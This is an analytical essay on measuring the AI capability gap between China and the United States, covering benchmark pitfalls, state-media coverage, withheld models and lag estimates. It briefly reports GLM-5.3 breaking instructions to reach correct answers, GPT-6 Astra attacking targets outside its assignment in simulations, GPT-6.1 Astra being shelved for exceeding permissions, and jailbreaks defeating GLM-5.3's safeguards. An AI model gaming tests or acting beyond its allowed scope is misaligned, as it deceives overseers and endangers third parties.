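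The proposal could still encourage other companies to do the same. They could let foreigners use even the largest models through a website or an app without a licence, while publishing the weights would require at least some paperwork. If more of them choose the easier route, the best open-weight model will become a worse guide to how capable the best Chinese model is, even if Beijing never refuses a licence.

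## Checking benchmark claims and state media coverage

Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 gave very different results, which can all be correct because they measured different things. News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026) reports that within a day of its release K3 led a ranking for building web pages and came third on a general index by the firm Artificial Analysis. The Japanese newspaper group Nikkei and the American company Weights & Biases placed it sixth, according to 聯合新聞網's *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6*. The American and British governments tested its hacking skills and found them "significantly below" those of the newest American models.

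### How a true score can mislead

The most familiar problem is contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems, and a fifth of a test's questions were in its training data. If it gets all of those right, it scores 20% + 0.6 × 80% = 68%. Developers often don't know this has happened, since popular tests and their answers are widely available online.

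Developers also choose which results to publish. A model exactly as good as its rival will beat it on about ten of twenty tests by luck, and a table showing only those ten makes the model look clearly better.

Benchmark scores also depend on how the test is run. A model that solves a problem 40% of the time will solve it at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, so a developer that counts the best of three can nearly double its score. The wording of the prompt also affects scores. When the US government tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it used a prompt that the company recommends for mathematics. Without the prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower.

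A developer can also tune a model for one leaderboard. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, where visitors vote for the better of two answers. Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation, and the version it released publicly ranked around 32nd. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. If 27 equally good variants each get a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

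### The checks in order

The first five checks take a few minutes each. The last two need someone who can run the model.

1. Find out which version took the test and whether the public can use it.
2. Find out who ran the test. If the developer did, look for an outsider's score on the same test.
3. Compare the settings, including attempts, tools, prompts and computing budget, with those the rivals had.
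4. Check whether the rivals in the comparison were the newest available.
5. Look for well-known tests that the developer left out.
6. See whether the model falls further behind a rival on questions that neither could have seen. A drop in its own score proves little, because the new questions may simply be harder.
7. Look at how the model got its answers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security firm Irregular found the model breaking its instructions in some tests.

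### DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

According to DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model of April 2026 was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI committed to its suite of tests beforehand, then downloaded the weights and ran them with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

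| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | −14 |
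| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | −17 |

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have inflated its scores. It reported 90.1% on GPQA-Diamond, almost exactly what CAISI found. International Business Times Australia's *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?* gives DeepSeek's reported score on SWE-Bench Verified as 80.6%, nearly seven points above CAISI's result. But the gap was even larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had a published score of 88.7% and scored 81% in CAISI's test. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this test tend to be lower than others', probably because of its prompts and computing budgets.

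Checking for missing tests explains more. DeepSeek's report left out the last three tests in the table. Its selection was flattering, but not absurdly so, because it included some tests that DeepSeek lost. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, V4 got 37.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 44.4%.

DeepSeek's V4 scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified but only 44% on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. This drop alone is weak evidence that DeepSeek trained on the public questions, because OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini fell just as far, from 73% to 41%. V4's deficit against Opus 4.6 is better evidence, since it grew from 5 points to 16. Contamination could explain this, but so could the difficulty of the tests. For example, every model CAISI compared scored at least 90% on all three mathematics tests, so these could hardly show which was best.

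CAISI combines the results using a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4 scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

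CAISI weights five fields equally, and two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one test each in this round. The three tests on which V4 did badly therefore carry about half the total weight, even though there were nine tests. Outsiders can't run PortBench, and CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the puzzles. An analyst who distrusted these three results would judge V4 to be about as good as Opus 4.6, much as DeepSeek claimed.

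Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.2 held up less well. The company placed the model's programming ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published three weeks after the release, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On PortBench, which is private, they scored 42% and 61%. GLM-5.2 scored lower on the public test too, so this time the result doesn't depend on questions that only CAISI has seen. Z.ai said its comparison assumed similar token use, though, and CAISI's settings may have differed.

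### What the Kimi K3 evaluation measured

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after K3's launch and before Moonshot published the weights. The two institutes ran only a few hacking tests because of the way K3 was hosted. The main one, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%. It never gained full control of the target, whereas the leading models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

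The second test simulates a company's network, with 32 steps between breaking in and finishing the attack. K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Real networks should be harder to attack, because the simulated one has no defenders and its designers deliberately built in a path for the attack.

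Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the American models in the comparison were unnamed and averaged 76.2%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench results for named models, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Opus 4.8 scored 38%. K3's 32% isn't far below the last two. Comparing the two reports is a little risky, since GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24% between them.

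The results don't contradict Moonshot's claims much. The company had conceded that K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but claimed that it beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 at programming and at working through tasks independently. The hacking tests draw on those skills but don't measure them directly. K3 is probably very good at programming and mediocre at hacking by the standards of July 2026.

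CAISI's 17 September assessment of GLM-5.3 is its newest of a Chinese model that other testers discuss. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI found it the best open-weight model at hacking.

### Whether CAISI is a fair judge

CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the export controls, and the administration it serves wants American models to win. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, came out of President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models included R1, released in January 2025, and the American ones included GPT-5, released that August, so the comparison was partly between an older model and a newer one. In NIST's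 press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI reported that DeepSeek lagged on performance, cost, security and adoption. In a December evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI (2025) also measured how closely answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, which may matter to a buyer but has no bearing on how capable the model is.

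There are still good reasons to trust CAISI's numbers. It has published findings that are inconvenient for the US government, such as that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests and that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out. Anyone can download the Chinese models and repeat the public tests, so a false score on those tests would be easy to expose.

Other testers have reached similar results. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on its narrow hacking tasks, as CAISI had. UK AISI works closely with CAISI, but Barry used Epoch AI's separate index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model. 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that a Japanese government institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at writing attack code as its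 predecessor.

One new test, by contrast, put a Chinese model first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli firm A Security built web applications with planted flaws, so no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86%. Each application had 14 flaws, so the gap between first and third place was a single flaw. The test included American models from Google, xAI and OpenAI but none from Anthropic. The result is useful for judging how cheap models do one job inside one firm's system, but it is weak evidence about the two countries.

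CAISI's scores for American models have a less obvious problem. CAISI tested Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with their developers' outer safeguards turned off, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. This makes sense for measuring ability, but the scores fail the first check on the list because the public couldn't use the models in that form. They suit an analyst who wants to know what Washington could do, but not a company choosing a model.

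### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

American developers' scores need the same scrutiny. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. On 3 September 2026, as OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave the model 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers between moves. It gave Astra 99.9% on another harness, which used memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test.

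Both numbers are accurate. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models, because the standard harness is the same for every developer. That is still more than double the previous best, the 30% that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored in July. A Chinese analyst who wants to know what OpenAI can achieve should pay more attention to the 99.9%, because OpenAI would use its own tools in practice. The 99.9% is misleading only when compared with another company's score on the standard harness.

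The case also suggests a limit to CAISI's results. CAISI runs every model through the same simple agent program, which is fair for comparing them. But if a better program can add 37 points to an American model's score on one test, a good Chinese team might get noticeably better results from V4 than CAISI did.

### A national model from the United Arab Emirates

Smaller countries have even more to gain from one impressive benchmark score. In September 2025 a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 presented K2 Think, an open-weight reasoning model unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. It has 32 billion parameters, and its makers claimed that it matched systems many times larger, including DeepSeek's V3.1, which has 671 billion.

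*Debunking the Claims of K2-Think* (2025), by the ETH Zurich researchers who run the mathematics testing site MathArena, reported that about half the problems in one of the mathematics tests were in the training data. The developers had also given K2 Think three attempts and used a second model to help choose among them, while its rivals got one attempt. Without this help, K2 Think was decent for its size but much weaker than the largest models. The claim failed the checks on settings and contamination, and outsiders could see this within days because the developers had published the weights and described their training data. Such problems would be much harder to detect if a country published only the score.

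K2 Think was also built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so it showed that a team in the Emirates could improve an existing model well, but not whether the country could train one from scratch.

### How Chinese state media handle AI news

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported on 9 October that the gap between Chinese and American models was about 3%, "the lowest on record". The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) shows that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, an American company, had calculated the figure four days earlier from a single leaderboard, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Lea cautioned that such rankings shift, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

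A 3% gap in scores also doesn't mean a 3% gap in ability. If 100 is a perfect score, DeepSeek lost 18.9 points and Anthropic 16.6, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14% larger. Seven weeks later, another scoreboard showed a much wider gap between Anthropic and a Chinese developer. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. The original K3 had scored 57 in July. The drop came from a change to Artificial Analysis's index, so scores from different months aren't comparable.

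State outlets often get favourable AI news from foreign analysts and leaderboards, which makes it more believable abroad and sometimes means it is true. An analyst should find the original source and apply the checks to that. In China, prominent coverage in *People's Daily* shows what the Communist Party's leaders want people to notice. Xinhua, the state news agency, supplies stories that many newspapers reprint, so fifty reports of a breakthrough may all come from one story. *Global Times* and CGTN address foreigners more directly and may just pass on a company's claims, as CGTN did with Huawei's planned cluster.

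*Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2022) compared articles in *People's Daily* with posts on the messaging service WeChat and found mostly enthusiasm about AI's economic promise in both, with little about its risks. Praise for a new model is therefore normal in Chinese coverage and is almost no evidence of the model's quality. Silence or criticism about a well-known Chinese model would be more informative. The study covers the years before ChatGPT, and coverage of risks has probably grown since.

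### Who amplified DeepSeek

Graphika found that accounts linked to China celebrated DeepSeek in January 2025. These were mostly the accounts of embassies, diplomats and state media, which posted on X, Facebook and Instagram as well as on Chinese platforms. They repeated news coverage of DeepSeek and the idea that it threatened American dominance. Most of this was open promotion, which other governments do too.

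Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells fake-account detection, looked for hidden promotion of DeepSeek by examining about 42,000 accounts that had discussed it. The company judged about 3,400 of them, or 8%, to be fake. It doesn't publish its full method, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 3,400 belonged to real people. Spammers and cryptocurrency promoters also use fake accounts to post about popular subjects, so Beijing may not have run them. Even if it ran all of them, the other 92% of the accounts were real, and DeepSeek's app was free and good. The fake accounts may have added to the excitement, but there is no good evidence that they caused it or moved Nvidia's share price.

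### American claims about winning

Since the White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025, American officials have used Chinese models to support opposite conclusions. When K3 topped the web-page ranking, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote "This is how you lose the AI race". He blamed limits on data centres, state regulations and proposals to make companies seek approval for new models. Days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, used the hacking evaluation of the same model to declare American dominance. Each chose a single measure that suited his argument, so their claims are better evidence of policy disputes in Washington than of K3's abilities.

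Congress has similar incentives. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say that Chinese open-weight models are near the frontier and that much of this progress was extracted from American models. Both claims may be true, but together they support new restrictions better than either would alone, because the first makes the threat look urgent and the second denies China the credit.

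Companies also test their rivals. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The finding is plausible, and researchers can repeat the GLM-5.3 tests because the weights are public. The comparison is weaker because Anthropic, rather than an independent tester, chose the techniques and would have blocked any that it knew worked on its own models.

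## Allowing for models that are not released

An analyst who has tested every model a rival has published knows only what the rival could do some months ago. Developers usually need weeks or months to test a finished model, teach it what to refuse and find enough chips to serve it. By the time it is released, its successor may already be running inside the company. Some developers also keep a finished model to themselves or give it to only a few users.

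Benchmark rankings miss most of these withheld models. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, but can score a model only if enough public results exist. Its May 2026 data list a Google research system, AI co-mathematician, as unreleased and without a score. Epoch AI says leading laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

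### Four American cases in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that the jump in capability had led it not to offer the model generally. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time the company had published a system card for a model it wasn't selling. The stated danger was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to a group of companies, including Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair their systems first. Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, quotes Anthropic as saying that a wider release would require better safeguards against dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to try these on a less risky model first.

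On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class that blocks hacking requests and sensitive biology questions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it also worked with the US government to launch Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) described it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest on OpenAI's scale. On 3 September OpenAI gave it to selected organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use those abilities in full.

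OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says the company dropped the plan because the model didn't reliably stay within what it had permission to do.

In the remaining case, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October without releasing the model that wrote them, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026).

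### How the cases look from Beijing

When a company first withholds a model, an observer in Beijing can't tell whether the reason is safety, cost or a wish to keep an advantage, because the immediate result is the same. The company's later behavior is more informative. If it was worried about safety, it will probably release the model once the safeguards work and keep blocking the dangerous functions. If the model was too expensive to run, the company will probably release it at a high price or in a smaller version. A company or government that wants an advantage will probably keep supplying only its allies.

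Anthropic roughly followed its stated plan, releasing a new model in its less powerful Opus line on 16 April and a Mythos-class model with safeguards in June. That fits the safety explanation, though cost may have contributed. *China is having another AI moment*, an Economist article in Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic charged $50 per million tokens of output for Fable 5, while DeepSeek charged $0.87 for V4. But the motive would make little difference to a Chinese security official. For two months American companies could search for flaws with a tool that Chinese companies lacked, and the same tool could find flaws to attack as well as to repair.

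OpenAI says it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeds its instructions. This is believable because a company that sells AI agents gains little by inventing such an embarrassing fault. The explanation also has some independent support. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) describes a simulation in which the earlier Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The British testers had switched off OpenAI's hacking safeguards, so ordinary users would see this less often, but the same fault in a successor would still be a good reason to delay its release.

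The mathematics manuscripts are the easiest of the four for a rival to check. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, so Chinese mathematicians can check them without trusting OpenAI. A hidden team of people could hardly have written 722 papers. The proofs don't show how many attempts failed, how much computing the successes took or what else the model can do. OpenAI also warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Still, Beijing can reasonably conclude that OpenAI has a model better at mathematics than any it sells.

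### What outsiders know about unreleased Chinese models

American analysts have much less evidence about Chinese models. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, quotes Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec, who says that China "operates models that are not publicly available". He points to government oversight of Alibaba and Tencent, but doesn't name any unreleased model or give evidence of what one can do. He concludes that the real gap "may be smaller or larger" than public comparisons suggest. His claim that China has unreleased models is almost certainly true in the weak sense that any large developer has models in testing, but it isn't evidence that Alibaba or Tencent has one far better than its public models.

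Alibaba keeps the weights of its flagship Qwen models private, but outsiders can test them through Alibaba's service. These models don't seem to be better than the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI gives a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max 150.2 points and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on the same day in April 2026, 151.6, a difference well within the margin of error. But Tencent reduced the hacking ability of Hy4 before releasing it, and outsiders don't know whether it kept a stronger version.

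DeepSeek is the best-documented Chinese example of a developer holding back a model. It released R1's weights about two months after publicly previewing the model.

There is no good public evidence that a Chinese state or military laboratory has a secret model near the frontier. The Cipher Brief reports that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek in modernising its healthcare. This is at most weak evidence that the military lacks a better model, because it wouldn't give a secret one to hospitals.

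Chip counts can't rule out a secret model either. A state laboratory would need about 33,000 H100s, running for 100 days at 35% utilisation, to do a training run of 10^26 calculations, five times the largest known Chinese runs. That many chips is just over 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total. Researchers might notice if dozens of well-known colleagues stopped publishing, but the Shenzhen lithography project shows that Beijing can hide a large team for a while.

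The Hindustan Times article argued in June that Beijing's failure to restrict its companies' models was some of the clearest evidence that the models were behind, since a government with something dangerous would be alarmed. Within weeks Chinese officials were discussing restrictions, and in October the Commerce Ministry proposed export licences for the most advanced models. By the article's reasoning, this is evidence that Chinese models have become more dangerous. But a government may also want licences as a bargaining chip, so neither the earlier inaction nor the later proposal is strong evidence about hidden models.

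Gaps between releases can also have an ordinary explanation. Ahmed cites a Reuters report that Z.ai postponed releases because it had lost access to chips. Outsiders can't tell from a gap alone whether the postponed model is unfinished, which would mean the company is further behind, or finished but withheld, which would mean it is closer than it looks.

### How analysts measure the public lag

The public lag is the time between one country's release of its best model and another country's release of an equally good one. Estimates for 2026 range from three to ten months, partly because analysts compare different things.

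Epoch AI calculated the gap between the best American and Chinese models from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model's score and found the last date when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months. The longest gap was 14 months, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024.

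Epoch AI's later estimate, for January to May 2026, was four months. It can't be directly compared with the earlier estimate of China's lag, which was three months longer, because it compared open-weight models with closed ones and used a more generous test. Epoch AI redrew random samples of the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of them. When it required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag was six months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of the open–closed gap was three months, so that gap may have grown slightly. The best open models are now mostly Chinese, so the open–closed gap is a fair substitute for the national one, but Meta led the open models for part of the earlier period.

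Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated the lag at 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It fitted a trend to measurements of the longest tasks models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

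Private tests give longer lags than public ones. The Hindustan Times article cites Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be unintentionally training for the public tests. The pattern has exceptions, such as in June, when Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat OpenAI's two-month-old GPT-5.5 on a new test of office work that it couldn't have been trained for. But CAISI, whose tests include a private one, placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was released six months before it.

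The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the British AI Security Institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month estimate came from 70 short tasks and the seven-month estimate from simulated attacks on networks, which the institute considers weaker evidence because there were fewer of them.

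| Estimate | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 (between 4 and 14) |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, many tests | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Tveit Ihle, before June 2026 | Chinese and American models | 4–6 on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, many tests | 6 |
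| British AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4–7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Barry, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6–7 |
| Ahmed, late November 2026 | Projection for Chinese models | Up to 9 |

Ahmed gives the highest recent estimate, but it has the least support. He argues that Chinese laboratories could fall up to nine months behind because they are losing rented chips and American companies have made distillation harder. Both causes are plausible, but he doesn't show how he derived nine months from them. He also presents Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months as a general gap, although Barry measured only hacking.

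SPAR (2026), a research project, compared 447 models and found that the measured gap varied almost fivefold depending on the metric. An analyst should therefore use a lag measured for the specific skill being assessed, where one exists. For general ability, about seven months is a reasonable middle value, since public tests give roughly four to six months and private tests give more.

### Correcting the lag for holding times

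Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April. A Chinese company finishes an equally good model in October and releases it in November. The public lag is seven months, from April to November, but the Chinese company reached the same ability nine months later, in October instead of January. In general,

true lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time,

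where the holding time is the period between finishing a model and releasing it. Here that gives 7 + 3 − 1 = 9 months.

If the Chinese company had held back its model for six months, it would have finished it in May, and the true lag would be 7 + 3 − 6 = 4 months. The correction reduces the lag whenever the follower holds back its models longer than the leader does. To have secretly drawn level in this example, China would have to hold back its best models for ten months. That seems unlikely for a company that needs customers, since a leading model can lose its place in the rankings within weeks, but a state laboratory without customers could do it.

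The three months and one month are rough guesses. On the American side, Fable 5 came 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI announced results for its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released o3 117 days later, on 16 April 2025, though the released version may have differed. On the Chinese side, R1 took about two months from preview to release. These are minimum holding times, because each company had its model before announcing it.

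If the public lag is five to eight months, and American developers hold models for one to four months before release and Chinese developers for one to three, the true lag could be three to eleven months, though either extreme is unlikely.

The relevant holding time ends when any company in the country releases an equally good model. On 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. CAISI tested both and found Mythos Preview clearly ahead on only two of nine tests, a set of software bugs and the attack-writing test ExploitBench. On PortBench, the private programming test, the scores were 80% and 78%, and GPT-5.5 did better on a set of hacking puzzles. Withholding Mythos Preview from the public therefore hid little general ability, but it hid much more attack-writing ability, where Mythos Preview led by 16 points.

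For general skills, an American holding time of less than a month may therefore be more accurate than three months. The correction should be larger for attacks on software, because Fable 5 and Astra were both released with those functions blocked.

Analysts can also count the same delay twice. If they date o3 from its announcement in December, the lag already includes OpenAI's holding time, and they shouldn't add it again.

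### What governments see and can forbid

Government testers have used several models that the public couldn't. In July, CAISI published scores for Mythos Preview, tested with its outer safeguards off. CAISI's British counterpart has tested Mythos 5 and a pre-release version of Astra. A Chinese analyst who distrusts a developer's claims can compare them with the testers' results, although the testers work for rival governments. Washington has no such source for unreleased Chinese models, because CAISI tests Chinese models after their release.

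Outsiders can see even less of classified use. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, according to The Cipher Brief, and signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Talks later broke down because the company wouldn't drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A few months later, however, Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 with the government's help. Beijing therefore can't assume that the American military can use every model an American company has built, or that a dispute with a company prevents the military from using its models.

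The US government has also restricted a model after its release. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The Hindustan Times article calls this the first time access to frontier AI had depended on US government approval. Later that month, UDN's *陸AI模型獲評世界第1 並列美巨頭衝擊矽谷* reported that officials were still considering whether to allow the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on cybersecurity and national security grounds. The restriction didn't last, since Fable 5.2 was on public sale by late November.

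Chinese officials would find it easier to see a ban aimed only at foreigners as an attempt to keep an advantage than as a safety measure. US officials could reply that they feared foreign hackers, and they may have had both motives.

No comparable Chinese order has become public. The October proposal would let the Commerce Ministry refuse an export licence, and officials can also apply pressure informally, as when they told companies orally not to buy Nvidia's chips. The public learned of the Fable 5 order at once because customers lost a service they were using, but no customers would notice if either government asked a company to keep quiet about a model that nobody had heard of.

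## Combining doubtful evidence into one estimate

An analyst studying a rival's AI work may have to give a minister one answer based on chip counts that differ by a factor of two, lag estimates ranging from three to eleven months, flattering benchmark scores and a few claims from unnamed officials. American intelligence agencies had the same problem with Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s and with Iraqi weapons before 2003. They got all three badly wrong, and have since declassified enough of their files for outsiders to see how.

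Five steps would have caught most of the errors:

1. Write down what somebody observed, and separately what the analyst assumed to get from there to a number.
2. For each piece of evidence, including missing evidence, ask how likely it would be if the rival were hiding something and how likely if it weren't.
3. Trace each source back to where its information came from, and don't count copies as confirmation.
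4. Give a range, and state what would have to be true at each end.
5. Name an observation that would change the estimate, and look for it.

Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, separated observation from assumption well in a briefing note he drafted in February 1961, which the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) reproduces. Kent wrote that Americans stood on "reasonably firm ground" about how the new Soviet missile performed, because they had monitored its test flights and photographed the test range. He called the evidence on how many missiles the Soviets had built and deployed "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no number, but felt the threat was too serious to leave it out.

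### Sources that copy one another

An analyst can combine evidence by multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece, but only if the pieces are independent. For example, The Information, an unnamed American official and Will DePue each reported that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwell chips. Suppose the analyst starts at 30%, or odds of 0.43, and thinks each report is three times as likely if the story is true as if it is false. If the reports were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 27, which gives a probability of 92%.

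But the later two reports may partly repeat the first, in which case they would be almost as likely to appear if the story were false as if it were true. If each of those two has a ratio of 1.2, the three reports together multiply the odds by only 4.3, and the probability is 65%. These ratios are guesses, but the drop from 92% to 65% comes entirely from assuming that the later reports partly copied the first.

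Copying also reduces the benefit of averaging numerical estimates. If two independent estimates each have a typical error of 40%, their average has a typical error of about 28%. If they share half of the error (measured as variance), the figure is about 35%, and if they share all of it, averaging doesn't help. Most estimates of Huawei's 2025 output drew on SemiAnalysis, so averaging them helps little.

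### The bomber gap of 1955

On 13 July 1955 American air attachés in Moscow watched an air show and counted 28 Bison bombers. US Air Force Intelligence reasoned that the Soviets owned about twice as many as they flew. It combined this estimate with guesses about the Bison factory's floor space and work shifts, and assumed that the Soviets would build a second factory. The National Intelligence Estimate of 1956, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years.

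*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection (Bird and Bird), reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how CIA economists found that the Air Force had overestimated Bison bomber production. The Air Force assumed that the factory made Bisons in batches of ten, but the tail numbers in attachés' photographs ran from 10 to 14, from 20 to 24 and from 30 to 34, with none in between. Other markings gave the dates of manufacture, which left no time to build the missing planes. The factory was therefore making Bisons in batches of five, and producing only about half as many as the Air Force thought.

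Years later some analysts suggested that the same planes had flown past twice, but nobody has confirmed it. The Soviets may have flown every Bison they had. In that case the count was accurate, and the error came from the American habit of doubling it. An analyst who sees one strong Chinese model and assumes that several better ones are behind it is reasoning the same way.

### The missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, weeks after testing an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The agencies dropped their bomber forecast, but according to Kaplan the Air Force kept the number 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The missiles were supposed to be ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961 according to the CIA's history, but at the end of 1961 or 1962 according to Kaplan.

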